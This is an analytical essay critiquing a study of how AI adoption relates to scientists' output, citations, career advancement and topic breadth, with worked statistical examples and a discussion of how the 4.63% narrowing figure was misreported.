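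A second group of 9,837 scientists, who adopted AI in their fifth year, could help separate the two. Hao and colleagues report the same pattern for them. According to the supplement's text, these scientists were matched with others on their first five years, but the graph's caption gives the first three. If the caption is right, a gap that opened in year four, before anyone in the group had used AI, would point to selection.

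The comparison group has a further problem, because it consists of scientists who *never* adopted AI. Nobody can know in a scientist's third year whether she will belong to it, since a single AI paper later in her recorded career would exclude her. The more papers she publishes, the more likely it is that one of them will be an AI paper, so the group loses many of its most productive members.

The figures from the earlier example show how much this can matter. Suppose that adopters and non-adopters are perfectly matched at year three, and that half of each group will go on to write five more papers and half 50. The adopters have already qualified, so they all stay in the comparison and average 27.5 later papers. Among the non-adopters, about 4% of the less productive scientists and 31% of the more productive ones are removed because they later publish an AI paper, and those who remain average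 23.7. Adopters therefore seem to publish 16% more, even though AI has not changed how many papers anyone writes.

That is more than the 9.61% that Hao and colleagues found. The example is extreme, since matched scientists probably differ less in their later output. If half later wrote 20 papers and half wrote 40, the false advantage would be only 2.6%. Even so, this kind of bias could explain a good part of a 10% difference.

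A common remedy is to compare each adopter with everyone who has not yet adopted, including people who will do so later. Kusumegi and colleagues used such a group in their reply and found that adopters' output rose about 7% more than the comparison group's. They consider this a low estimate, because some people in the comparison group later adopted language models and may have benefited too. Hao and colleagues' data would allow the same approach.

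The comparison also includes surprisingly few non-adopters (1,926). They greatly outnumber adopters in the database, but here there are nearly six adopters for each non-adopter. The result therefore depends heavily on how the team chose the non-adopters, and the supplement describes them only as having "comparable" early records.

### Scientists before and after their first AI paper

Comparing scientists' work with their own earlier work also helps account for differences between people. Gao and Wang did this for authors who had published at least ten papers between 2000 and 2019, over careers of at least five years. They found that the share of an author's papers that became hits rose right after the author's first AI paper. The rise was smaller for women and for authors from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups.

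This design avoids some of the problems in the *Nature* comparison. A prolific author does not automatically have a high hit rate, because it is a share of papers, not a count. Stable differences in talent or reputation also matter less when the same person appears on both sides of the comparison.

But Gao and Wang counted only people with at least three AI papers as AI researchers. Someone whose first AI paper attracted no interest might never write a third, and the analysis would then leave out that failure. A scientist's first AI paper may also coincide with a new collaborator, grant or job. Gao and Wang make no causal claim, and describe the higher citation rate of AI papers as a correlation.

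### Evidence from AlphaFold

Studies of a single tool can compare more similar scientists. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, with other structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They matched researchers on their earlier records and checked that the two groups' careers had been following similar paths. The study has a potential conflict of interest because its publisher, the Innovation Growth Lab, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind, though the lab states that it kept full control of the analysis.

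Publication rates rose by 2.5% for researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 and by 5.1% for laboratories. Papers that built on it received 25% to 30% more citations. An earlier analysis by Yu, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson cite, found that authors who adopted the tool published no more papers but received 8% more citations. These estimates are much closer to Hao and colleagues' matched figures than to their headline ratios, and all of them suggest that AI increases citations more than output.

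Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also looked at other recent advances in structural biology, including some that did not involve AI. Scientists who built on those advances had similar gains in publications and citations. Part of AI's apparent advantage may therefore come from adopting any successful new method early. Comparing AI users with everyone else cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of early adoption, because many non-users adopted no new method.

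A sudden release offers another kind of test of AI's effects, because scientists do not choose when it happens. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, examines the release of hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, almost overnight, in July 2021. Since then, the rate at which scientists determine protein structures by experiment has hardly changed.

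Yet Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than non-users. The two findings can both be true if the most active structural biologists were the first to take up the tool, or if users produced more while others produced less. In either case, there was no large increase across the field as a whole.

### A randomised experiment

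The most reliable way to remove selection bias is to assign access to AI at random. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* with 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024. They randomly chose about half of the preprints and emailed AI-written comments to their authors, and sent nothing for the rest. Prolific authors, rich laboratories and fashionable fields were equally likely to be in either group, so the researchers could attribute a difference between the groups to the emails.

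Authors who received comments posted 12.55% more revised versions in the following month. Because few authors revise a preprint in a given month, this amounted to only about five extra revisions per 1,000 papers. The effect was clearest among authors early in their careers and those with fewer well-cited papers. In the *Nature* comparison, by contrast, AI users appear as the most productive and most cited scientists, which may be partly because the comparison reflects who takes up AI as well as what AI does for them.

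The experiment tested feedback on finished manuscripts, not the use of AI in research, and it did not measure citations or the number of papers written. Wang and colleagues collected both groups' preprints for the next year to see whether the emails had led authors to use language models themselves. Detectable use rose by 5.29% among authors who had shown little sign of it before. Those preprints could also show whether these authors published more, but such a small change in AI use would probably affect output too little to detect. Measuring the effect on careers would require giving randomly chosen scientists much more substantial help from AI and following them for years.

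## Do AI users become research leaders sooner?

Hao and colleagues estimate that junior scientists who use AI first lead a project 7.33 years after their first paper, compared with 8.70 years for other junior scientists. The gap is 1.37 years, or 15.75% (the first preprint put it at about four years). This comparison is unadjusted. The team matched AI users with similar non-users to study output and citations, but reports no such matching for the move to project leader, so Brown goes too far in writing that AI users advanced faster than "comparable peers".

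### Reading a career from author lists

The researchers used author order to infer when each scientist first took charge of a project, because OpenAlex does not record this. They noted the years of the scientist's first paper in any author position, first paper as last author (if any) and final paper. They counted junior scientists who stopped publishing without having been last author as having left academia.

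Suppose a chemist publishes her first paper in 2001, as the third of five authors. She is last author for the first time in 2009, after a wait of eight years, and publishes her final paper in 2018. A colleague who publishes from 2001 to 2006 and is never last author leaves as a junior.

This method only works if the last author is the leader. Deliberately alphabetical author lists could mislead it, but they are rare in every discipline, ranging from 1.05% of papers in materials science to 1.89% in physics. Hao and colleagues also looked at contribution statements, in which authors report what each of them did. These suggest that scientists' work changes along with their position on the author list. Junior scientists mostly reported technical work, such as running experiments and analysing data. The share of conceptual work, such as developing ideas and writing, rose during their junior years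 to 60% or more when they first became last authors, and then levelled off.

But a postdoctoral researcher who supervises one small project may be its last author without having their own laboratory, and anyone who publishes alone also counts as a last author by this definition. The 1.37 years therefore don't measure how much sooner AI users become professors. The definition of "leaving academia" is just as loose. It includes a biologist who moves to a company and stops publishing, but also one who takes a university post in computer science, which the study excludes.

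### Who is in the sample

The analysis covers 2,282,029 careers, about half of them in medicine. The team left out people whose papers all appeared in a single year and people who were already last authors when they started, because neither group shows a move from junior to leader. It also left out everyone who published after 2022, because the outcome of those careers is not yet known. As the researchers describe it, this rule removes even scientists who have already become leaders, although the author lists on their papers show when they did.

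Because of the 2022 cut-off, the team counts scientists as having left after roughly three years without publishing. When scientists in the data paused and later resumed publishing, 76.94% of the pauses lasted three years or less. The rest lasted longer, so some of the people counted as having left will return. The team repeated the analysis using thresholds of two and four years, which gave samples of 2,858,901 and 1,947,315 people, and AI adopters still became leaders sooner. But all three versions exclude people who are still publishing.

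### From waiting times to an average

Hao and colleagues did not simply average the waits. They used a birth-death model, a tool from the mathematics of populations, in which scientists enter the junior group at random at one steady rate and leave it at another. They modelled the juniors who became leaders separately from those who left academia. Under these assumptions, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the share of people still waiting after *t* years is:

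S(t) = e^(−λt)

A higher rate λ means shorter waits. In this distribution, someone who has waited two years is as likely to be promoted in the coming year as someone who has waited twelve.

The team calculated the average for waits of more than one year:

Mean wait = 1/λ + 1

Because the chance of promotion is constant, a person who has waited a year can expect to wait another 1/λ years, just like a newcomer. Adding the first year gives the formula. The paper reports the two means but not λ, which we can calculate from the formula as about 0.158 for adopters and 0.130 for other juniors. The other figures in this table follow from those rates.

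| | AI adopters | Other juniors |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.158 | 0.130 |
| 1/λ | 6.33 years | 7.69 years |
| Mean wait (1/λ + 1) | 7.33 years | 8.69 years |
| Median wait | 5.4 years | 6.3 years |
| Chance of promotion in the coming year | 14.6% | 12.2% |
| Still waiting after ten years | 24% | 31% |

The mean for other juniors is 8.69 instead of 8.70 because λ is rounded. The gap between the medians is slightly under a year, smaller than the gap between the means, because a minority of very long waits pulls both means up. All these figures describe people who eventually led a project. Most juniors in the sample never led one, so the figures can't be used as forecasts for a new doctoral student.

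Exponential curves fit the waiting times in both groups very closely. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when a curve passes through every point, is 0.995 for adopters and 0.987 for the others. But a close fit does not explain why one group moved faster. Similar curves might fit juniors in small and large laboratories just as well, and a difference in λ between those groups would not prove that laboratory size had caused it. The fit also does not confirm the birth-death account of careers, because the team estimated λ as a single number without measuring the entry and exit rates behind it, and any process with a steady yearly chance of promotion would produce the same curve.

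### How unfinished careers could create a gap

The sample leaves out people who are still publishing, which limits how long a wait it can include. A scientist who started in 1990 could have waited up to 32 years for a first last-authorship and still be in the sample. One who started in 2005 could have waited at most 17, because anyone who waited longer was still publishing after 2022.

If promotion worked identically for people who started in 1990 and in 2005, with a λ of 0.130 for both, the average wait among those whose waits ended by 2022 would be 8.1 years for the 1990 group and 6.4 years for the 2005 group. The later group would seem to have been promoted 1.7 years sooner, which is more than the gap Hao and colleagues found between AI adopters and non-adopters.

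AI use has grown so fast that adopters probably started their careers later, on average, than non-adopters. Some of the 1.37 years may therefore reflect when they started rather than their use of AI. The bias is likely to be smaller than in the example, because the starting dates of real adopters and non-adopters overlap a great deal. Researchers could remove most of it by comparing people who started in the same year and including juniors who have not yet become research leaders. Standard methods from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, would count a junior who is still publishing after twelve years as having waited at least twelve years.

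The date of AI adoption matters too. The first preprint describes sorting scientists by whether they had published an AI-augmented paper, but does not mention requiring that paper to come before their promotion. Without that requirement, someone who became a leader in 2005 and first used AI in 2018 would count as an adopter, although AI could not have sped up her promotion. As in the comparison of output, prolific authors are also more likely to be labelled adopters, and they probably become last authors sooner whatever methods they use.

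### The odds of leading a project

The team also estimated how many juniors became leaders at all. The probability was 45.00% for adopters, which the paper describes as 13.64% higher than for other juniors. This is almost certainly a relative difference, which puts the other juniors at 39.6%, or 5.4 percentage points lower. If it meant percentage points, their figure would be 31.4%, but the researchers express their other career results in relative terms. The 15.75% difference in time to leadership, for example, is 1.37 years as a share of 8.70. The sample contains only finished careers, so the remaining juniors, about 55% of adopters and 60% of the others, stopped publishing without becoming leaders.

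The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. For four of the six disciplines, the paper gives a t-value of at least 1.40 and a P value below 0.2. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were the same. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, which here would take a t-value of about 2. The other two disciplines apparently did not meet even the 0.2 threshold.

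The result is this uncertain despite a sample of more than two million people because the test compares yearly values rather than individuals. Each discipline has 46 values for adopters and 46 for non-adopters. The test also does not pair values from the same year, so any change in promotion rates over four decades adds noise. Comparing the two groups within each year might give a clearer answer.

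Leaving out unfinished careers also affects this result, possibly in the opposite direction. People who are still publishing are probably more likely to have become leaders than those who have stopped, so excluding them makes both promotion rates too low. If adopters started later, more of their leaders will be missing, and the real difference could be larger than the paper reports.

Adopters who did leave academia stayed for about as long as other leavers, or slightly longer.

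### Smaller teams with fewer juniors

AI papers have fewer authors than other papers, and most of the difference is in junior scientists. The comparison covers 33.5 million papers.

| Average per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −0.90 (31%) |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −0.43 (11%) |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −1.33 (19%) |

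Differences between specialties might explain why AI teams are smaller, since a hospital trial needs far more people than a paper on a new way to analyse brain scans. Some of the papers flagged as AI research also come from machine learning journals and conferences, where team size may have little to do with how natural science laboratories work. Publication dates cannot easily explain the difference, because research teams have grown over the decades and most AI papers are recent, so one would expect AI teams to be larger.

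One interpretation is that AI replaces junior scientists. A laboratory that once needed students to count cells under a microscope might train a neural network to do it and take on fewer students. If so, beginners who found a place might advance quickly, but fewer people would get the chance to learn research by doing its routine work.

The other interpretation is that AI projects are usually computational, and computational projects need fewer people. Someone analysing an existing set of protein structures does not need colleagues to grow cells or recruit patients, with or without AI. In that case, AI has not removed anyone from a team, and opportunities for juniors would shrink only if laboratories did more computational work and fewer experiments.

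The second interpretation seems more plausible for most of the period. The support vector machines and image-recognition networks that dominate the data could take over particular tasks, but they could not do most of what a doctoral student does. Researchers could test the two interpretations by comparing AI papers with other computational papers in the same specialty, or by comparing the size of individual laboratories before and after they took up AI, but Hao and colleagues report neither comparison.

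Newer systems can do more of a beginner's work. *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk*, an online summary of a feature in *Nature*, reports researchers' impressions rather than counts of jobs. According to the summary, many researchers think that AI is already reducing demand for people who write code or do basic data analysis, tasks that often fall to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Speaking of some basic roles in areas such as computer modelling, Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says, "AI is doing this much better than entry-level scientists".

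To illustrate the appeal of a more general AI assistant, Xu told Brown that few people raise their hands when he asks an audience whether AlphaFold would be useful in their own research. When he asks whether they would like a junior PhD student, 80% to 90% say yes. But a laboratory that wants an extra assistant may still want to keep its current students.

Smaller teams could also help explain why adopters seem to be promoted more often. Every paper has one last author, however many people worked on it, so smaller teams leave more last-author positions per person. The promotion rate could therefore rise without anyone becoming better at leading research. If the order of names were random, a member of a five-person team would be last author on one paper in five, compared with one in seven for a member of a seven-person team.

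A fall in the number of beginners would have a similar effect. Suppose a field has room for 1,000 new leaders. If 2,525 juniors compete for those positions, 39.6% succeed, and if only 2,222 compete, 45% do. That matches the difference between the study's two groups, but the number of new leaders is the same in both cases. The career data can't show this loss of beginners, because students whom no laboratory hires never appear on a paper.

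### Differences by region, gender and ethnicity

Scientists who adopt AI are less likely to leave research than those who don't. The difference is clear in Asia-Pacific and North America but much smaller in Africa and South America, where scientists in general are more likely to leave. The difference is similar across universities, companies, government agencies and other types of institution.

Men leave less often than women, and AI use is associated with a larger reduction in dropout for men. White researchers and those of Asian or Pacific Islander descent leave less often than Black and Hispanic researchers. AI use is associated with lower dropout among the first two groups, but much less so among Black researchers.

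Hao and colleagues determined each scientist's region from the institutions listed in OpenAlex. OpenAlex does not record gender or ethnicity, so they inferred both from names. This is often unreliable because men and women share many names, as do different ethnic groups, and errors can be more frequent for some groups than for others. The gender analysis also includes only 502,336 people, or 22% of the career sample, and the ethnicity analysis includes 1,438,544, or 63%.

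The study includes only papers in English, which could distort the regional comparison. A Brazilian scientist who keeps publishing, but only in Portuguese, would seem to have left research, so the study could exaggerate dropout in South America and in parts of Africa where scientists publish in French or Portuguese. It could also hide some of the benefit of AI there, if adopters who stay in research switch to journals that the study does not cover. Hao and colleagues call the demographic results preliminary and leave the causes of the differences to future research.

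## What does it mean that AI research covers 4.63% less ground?

Unlike the career results, the claim that AI narrows science comes from comparing papers rather than people. It relies mainly on a measure that Hao and colleagues call knowledge extent, which is the distance from the centre of a sample of papers to the paper farthest from it. Each paper's position is its SPECTER 2.0 embedding.

### Calculating knowledge extent

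Papers without AI outnumber AI papers by about 130 to one, and a larger group usually covers more ground because it has more chances to include an unusual paper. The team therefore compared samples of equal size, adapting an approach from earlier research that measured a field's breadth by counting the distinct phrases in a fixed number of its papers.

For each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random. They averaged the positions of the papers in each sample to find its centre, measured how far every paper lay from that centre, and kept only the largest distance. For *n* papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

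c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

KE = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here c is the centre, KE is the knowledge extent, and the double bars mean straight-line distance in the 768-dimensional space. Any one draw might include a very unusual paper, so the team repeated the procedure 1,000 times and compared the medians.

The median extent was 4.63% lower for AI papers, and AI papers had the smaller extent in all six disciplines. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first preprint, had put the gap at 4.96%. The extents in the published charts lie between about 11 and 14, so the gap is roughly 0.6 on a scale that has no natural unit. The P values are below 0.001 in every discipline, which shows that the two groups differ. They don't show that the difference is large, because they come from resampling the same papers and would get smaller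 with more rounds of resampling.

Hao and colleagues call knowledge extent a "diameter", although it is a distance from the centre to the edge, which is closer to a radius. In the abstract, they call it a "volume", which is more misleading. Shrinking the radius by 4.63% reduces a circle's area by 9% and a sphere's volume by 13%. In 768 dimensions, it would leave a ball with less than a quadrillionth of its original volume. The 4.63% figure makes sense only as a difference in distance. It does not mean that AI papers leave out 4.63% of topics, or that 4.63% of topics have disappeared.

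### What the farthest paper can show

A maximum depends on one extreme case, so it can mislead. For example, two groups might each have five papers on a line. Group A has four papers at 0 and one at 10, while Group B has papers at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2 | 5 |
| Knowledge extent | 8 | 5 |
| Average distance between two papers | 4 | 5 |
| Entropy, with the line cut into five equal segments | 0.50 | 1.61 |

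Group A has the larger knowledge extent, because its cluster of four papers pulls the centre towards 0 and leaves the paper at 10 a long way out. Most people would still call group B broader, because its papers cover five different topics, while four of the papers in group A are on the same one.

In a sample of 1,000 papers, a single paper barely moves the centre, but the extent depends on the paper farthest from it. The median extent over many samples is about the distance that one paper in 1,440 exceeds. The 4.63% is therefore a difference between the outer edges of two groups, and the other 99.9% of papers could be arranged in many ways without changing it.

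Errors in the data also tend to end up at the edge. OpenAlex assigns papers to disciplines automatically, so a misfiled history paper could appear in geology, far from the other geology papers. A record whose "abstract" is really a copyright notice would probably be an outlier too. Either would be unlikely to enter the AI group, because the classifier flags only text that resembles AI research. If one in 1,000 non-AI records had such an error, 63% of the non-AI samples would contain at least one, and the errors could determine the median. Hao and colleagues got consistent results with the papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective database, which makes faulty records a less likely explanation. But they still used OpenAlex's discipline labels for this check, so misfiled papers could remain.

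### Knowledge entropy

The team's other measure of breadth, knowledge entropy, is less sensitive to outliers because it depends on how all the papers in a sample are distributed. To calculate entropy in its standard form, one divides the space into regions, finds the share *s* of papers in each, and adds up the results:

H = −Σ s ln(s)

Entropy is zero if every paper is in the same region and highest if each region has the same number of papers. In the example, group B's entropy is well above group A's, as it should be.

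AI papers had lower entropy in all six disciplines, which means they were spread less evenly as well as over less ground. A few stray papers could not easily produce both results, so the entropy result is the best answer to the worry about using a maximum.

The entropy comparison gives an incomplete answer because the Methods section has no formula for entropy and does not explain how the team divided up the space. The values in the charts run from about 5.6 to 6.4. Papers spread evenly over about 400 regions would have an entropy of 6 if the team used natural logarithms, but in base 2 it would take only 64 regions. Hao and colleagues also don't express the entropy gap as a percentage, so readers can tell which group is more concentrated but not by how much.

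Standard entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart the regions are. Papers divided among ten ways of reading a lung scan can have the same entropy as papers divided among ten unrelated diseases. The average distance between two papers, also shown in the table, avoids this problem and uses every paper. The team measured distances between 1,000 pairs of AI papers and 1,000 pairs of other papers, but only to check that a simplified version of the space gave similar distances. They reported how well the two versions agreed, but not whether the AI pairs were closer together than the other pairs.

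### Subfields, tiers and publication dates

AI papers could look narrow because they come from only a few parts of each discipline. For instance, if most AI papers in medicine were about imaging, they would cover less ground than medicine as a whole, even if AI imaging papers were as varied as other imaging papers.

Hao and colleagues divided the disciplines into more than 200 subfields, and AI papers covered less ground than other papers in over 70% of them. That share would be about half if AI papers were no narrower than others, so the pattern is real but far from universal. In as many as 75 or so subfields, AI papers covered at least as much ground as the rest.

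Small subfields may make the pattern look stronger than it is. The supplement lists 252 subfields, an average of about 1,200 AI papers each if every paper belonged to only one. Some subfields therefore probably have too few AI papers to fill a 1,000-paper sample without repeats. If the team allowed repeats, the AI sample for a subfield with 300 AI papers would contain at most 300 different papers, while the non-AI sample would contain nearly 1,000. The AI sample would then tend to have a smaller extent just because it had fewer chances to include an outlier. The team does not explain in the Methods section how it handled these cases.

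The team also tested whether the gap arises from the kinds of topic in which scientists use AI. They ranked topics by how much data they had, how strongly funders favoured AI research on them, how much attention their non-AI papers had received, and how disruptive those papers had been. For each factor, they divided the topics into ten tiers and compared AI papers with other papers in the same tier. AI papers covered less ground in every tier. A preference for data-rich topics therefore cannot account for the whole gap, although it may help explain why AI papers cluster.

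Hao and colleagues conclude that AI research covers less ground within each topic, but the tiers are too broad to show that. The supplement sorts papers into 1,883 topics, so a tier would hold nearly 190 topics on average. AI papers might concentrate on 20 of those topics and still cover as much ground as other papers within each one. The comparison also adjusts for only one factor at a time, so it does not rule out that a combination of factors explains the difference.

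Publication dates could also create a gap. The samples draw on papers from 1980 to 2025, but most AI papers are recent. A non-AI sample will include more papers from the 1980s and 1990s, on subjects scientists have since abandoned and in language they no longer use. That alone could make it look broader. The team's separate analysis of papers published since 2023 largely addresses this problem, because all of those papers appeared within little more than two years. AI papers still had lower extent and entropy. The supplement shows this only in charts, without giving the size of the gap, so it is unclear how much of the 4.63% remains when dates are similar.

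### Do AI papers share topics or just words?

A more serious objection is that papers selected for similar wording should lie closer together, whatever they are about. The classifier selects papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of AI papers, and SPECTER 2.0 then places papers according to the same titles and abstracts.

If a paper on detecting tumours and a paper on detecting earthquakes both use a convolutional neural network, their abstracts will probably share phrases about training data, layers and accuracy. If the same scientists had used a microscope and a seismometer instead, their abstracts would have had much less in common. The embedding would probably put the two AI papers closer together than the other two, even though the subjects are equally far apart in both cases.

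The effect would not have to be large. Suppose that differences in subject and differences in method contribute independently to the distance between a paper and the centre. As with the sides of a right-angled triangle, their squares then add up:

distance² = subject² + method²

If a distance is 4.63% shorter, its square is about 9% smaller, because 0.9537² is 0.91. If method accounted for 9% of the squared distance, and all AI papers used the same method, they would show the whole 4.63% gap while covering as many subjects as other papers. But AI papers use many methods, from support vector machines to chatbots, so method would have to account for somewhat more than 9% to explain the whole gap. That is still plausible for abstracts that spend several sentences on how the work was done.

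SPECTER 2.0 also learned from citations, which may reduce the influence of wording. But scientists who use the same AI technique often cite the same technical papers, so citations could also make AI papers appear closer together. The team repeated the analysis with another formula for distance, but this can't show whether wording or citations had that effect, because the positions still come from the same text.

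The subfield results are some evidence against the objection. If shared vocabulary always made AI papers look more alike, they should look narrower in nearly every subfield, but in up to 30% of subfields they don't. Vocabulary could still explain much of the average gap if AI papers in those subfields cover enough additional subjects to offset its effect.

*When AI Meets Science* provides partly independent evidence. It counts only papers that use AI as a research method, a stricter test than resemblance to writing about AI, and reports that AI-based work is concentrated in a few topics. But these topics have strong ties to computer science. In Hao and colleagues' supplement, the most common topic labels on their AI papers include "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition". These labels describe techniques, so a count of topics that includes them will make AI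 papers look concentrated even if they study subjects as different as glaciers and kidneys.

The most direct test would repeat the calculation for papers that share some other method. Researchers could train a similar classifier to find papers that use mass spectrometry, which identifies substances by the mass of their molecules, or computer simulation without AI, and then compare 1,000 of these papers with 1,000 others from the same discipline. If papers that use mass spectrometry also covered about 5% less ground, the AI result would be weak evidence of an effect specific to AI. If their gap were close to zero, the objection would be much weaker.

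No one appears to have published this test, although much of the material exists. Hao and colleagues have a set of nanotechnology papers from their citation comparison, but they do not report the knowledge extent of those papers. *When AI Meets Science* uses lists of 153 terms for linear models and 48 for other statistical methods, which could supply more comparison groups. Researchers could also delete AI terms from the abstracts, recalculate the positions and see how much of the gap remained.

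### A narrow group within science

Even if AI papers cover fewer subjects, that doesn't mean science covers fewer subjects than before. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are only 0.75% of the total. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad literature doesn't remove any subjects from it.

AI would reduce the range of science only if it displaced other work. For example, a geologist might stop studying a remote volcano, where measurements are scarce, and train a neural network on satellite images instead. If nobody else studied the volcano, science would have lost a subject. Comparing AI papers with other papers cannot show whether this happened, because the comparison includes no estimate of what AI users would otherwise have studied.

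If AI papers displaced other papers, the effect across the whole dataset would also be too small to reduce the extent of science by anything like 4.63%. A random sample of 1,000 papers from the full collection contains, on average, seven or eight that use AI. Suppose each of these replaced a paper that was as likely as any other to be the farthest from the centre, and could never be the farthest itself. The other 992 or 993 papers still could be, so the sample's expected extent would hardly change.

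AI could have a larger effect in subfields where it is common, and the share of papers that use it is growing. It could also influence scientists who do not use it, for example if funders and journals came to favour questions suited to AI. Non-AI papers would then become narrower too, and the gap between the two groups might shrink even as science as a whole narrowed. This is another reason not to use the gap to measure the overall narrowing.

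### Has science as a whole become narrower?

To find out, researchers would need to draw equal-sized samples from the entire literature each year and track their breadth. They could then check whether breadth fell more in subfields that adopted AI early than in those that adopted it late. Hao and colleagues do not report such a series, although they calculated the extent of individual subfields for another purpose.

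Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The physics, mathematics and computer science papers came from arXiv, a public preprint archive, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. For each year, the team measured the average difference between pairs of papers on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of words) to 1 (no words in common). They did this once with all words and once with only scientific terms.

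Topic diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics but fell steadily in computer science from 2015. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this fall to the field's convergence on subjects such as deep learning and generative AI. The decline began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Computer science is not among the six disciplines that Hao and colleagues studied.

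In health and life sciences, diversity appeared to fall, and to fall faster after 2022. But Bekkerman and colleagues found that many of the terms the papers shared came from standard statements about licences, data and each author's contribution. Journals had increasingly required these statements, so papers on unrelated diseases contained the same phrases. After the team removed 105 such phrases from the analysis of scientific terms, the trends became much closer to the flat ones in physics and mathematics. Shared wording can therefore look like shared subject matter in a very large collection of papers. The *Nature* study used only titles and abstracts, so the same thing may not have happened there, but the finding makes the objection about vocabulary harder to dismiss.

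The flat trends are evidence against the idea that physics, biology or medicine has become dramatically narrower over the past ten years, but they do not show that AI has had no effect. There are so few AI papers that modest displacement would not be visible in an average over a whole discipline, and diversity might have risen without AI. The analysis also starts in 2015, when scientists had already been using machine learning for decades.

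*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which analyzes 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, is less reassuring about medicine. It reports that large language models at first expanded the space of knowledge but eventually contracted it in medicine. If the direction can change within a few years, a single figure for 1980 to 2025 may hide such reversals. But Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of the apparent narrowing in this area of research to standard wording, so the result needs a similar check.

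Other research measures the breadth of individual papers rather than of whole fields. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that the topics assigned to a typical paper have become more closely related over time, while the range of knowledge that papers cite has stayed level or widened slightly. A field can become broader while its papers become more specialised. For example, if ten biologists who wrote general papers about forests each began studying a different species of beetle, each paper would be narrower, but the group would cover more beetle species than before.

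### How the figure is reported

Much of the confusion begins in the *Nature* paper. Hao and colleagues accurately write in the main text that AI research "is associated with" a smaller knowledge extent than conventional research, but in the summary they write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". There they present a difference between two groups as a change over time, caused by AI, and suggest that it applies to all of science. Even "contraction", the paper's usual word for the result, implies that something used to be larger.

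The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* goes further, stating that AI shrinks the volume of topics studied "overall". Physics World reports that using AI "collectively leads to a shrinking of research focus". AAP's headline, *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies*, could even suggest that the studies themselves are getting smaller. Zhao's more careful headline, that AI "may have shrunk science", still refers to science as a whole.

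It would be more accurate to say that, in equal-sized samples, the most unusual AI papers are 4.63% closer to the centre of their group than the most unusual non-AI papers are to theirs. That is too clumsy for a headline, which could instead say "AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers", as long as the article explains that shared vocabulary may have affected the result.

Research papers have since repeated the misreading. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* cites the study as finding that AI adoption reduces the collective diversity of topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reports the result as "the volume of studied topics has narrowed by 4.63%", although Hao and colleagues give no earlier volume for comparison.

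## Why does AI-assisted research cluster on some topics?

AI is common in research on some topics and almost absent from others. In most of the fields that *When AI Meets Science* covers, the five largest topics account for about 20 percentage points more of the papers that use AI than of the papers that don't. Papers using other methods are no more concentrated than papers that report no method. This suggests that the clustering has something to do with AI in particular, although "other methods" includes many techniques, any one of which might cluster as much as AI does.

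Hao and colleagues considered four explanations. For three of them, they sorted papers into OpenAlex's 1,883 topics and checked whether the share of papers using AI rose or fell with another feature of the topic. They reported the results as correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship.

| Possible explanation | What the team measured | Result |
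|---|---|---|
| Some topics naturally suit AI | Whether citations to AI papers come from AI papers or from others | More come from others |
| AI goes to topics that were already influential or original | Average citations and disruption scores of the topic's non-AI papers | Correlations below 0.1 in size |
| Funders favour AI research on some topics | How far the chance of funding for the topic's AI papers differs from the average | Correlations below 0.1 in size |
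| Some topics have more data | How often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in the topic's titles and abstracts | Correlations of 0.24, 0.36 and 0.43 in the three eras |

The team examined topics' prior impact to find out whether researchers use AI less on topics that would have been marginal anyway. Apparently they do not, since AI use was about as common on little-cited topics as on highly cited ones. But average citations per paper do not show how many people work on a topic, because a topic with 50,000 papers can have the same average as one with 500.

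To measure funding, the team collected 31.1 million acknowledgements of support from 32,437 agencies. These show who funded a paper, but not who funded the data it used. If an agency paid for a large genetic database ten years ago, the measure would not count that contribution, even if the database is the reason geneticists now use AI.

The citation test is weak evidence on whether some topics suit AI. Only 0.75% of the papers in the study use AI, so most citations to AI papers would come from non-AI papers even if each AI paper cited AI research 100 times as often as other papers did. Hao and colleagues conclude from this test that AI and non-AI research do not obviously differ in topic choice. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that AI use varies with the amount of data.

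### Counting the word "data"

Of the four explanations, the team found that only data abundance mattered. This is plausible because a neural network learns from examples, so a scientist with a million labelled images can use one more easily than a scientist with twelve fossils. The correlation also rose from each era to the next, as one might expect if larger models need more data.

A straight-line relationship accounts for 6%, 13% and 18% of the variation (the squares of the correlations), so most of the variation is unexplained in each case.

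The measure is also indirect, because it counts uses of the word "data" rather than the amount of data. Reporting "data from 12 patients" in an abstract raises a topic's score, and so does complaining that data are lacking. An astronomer who writes about "observations" or a chemist who writes about "spectra" may have far more data without using the word.

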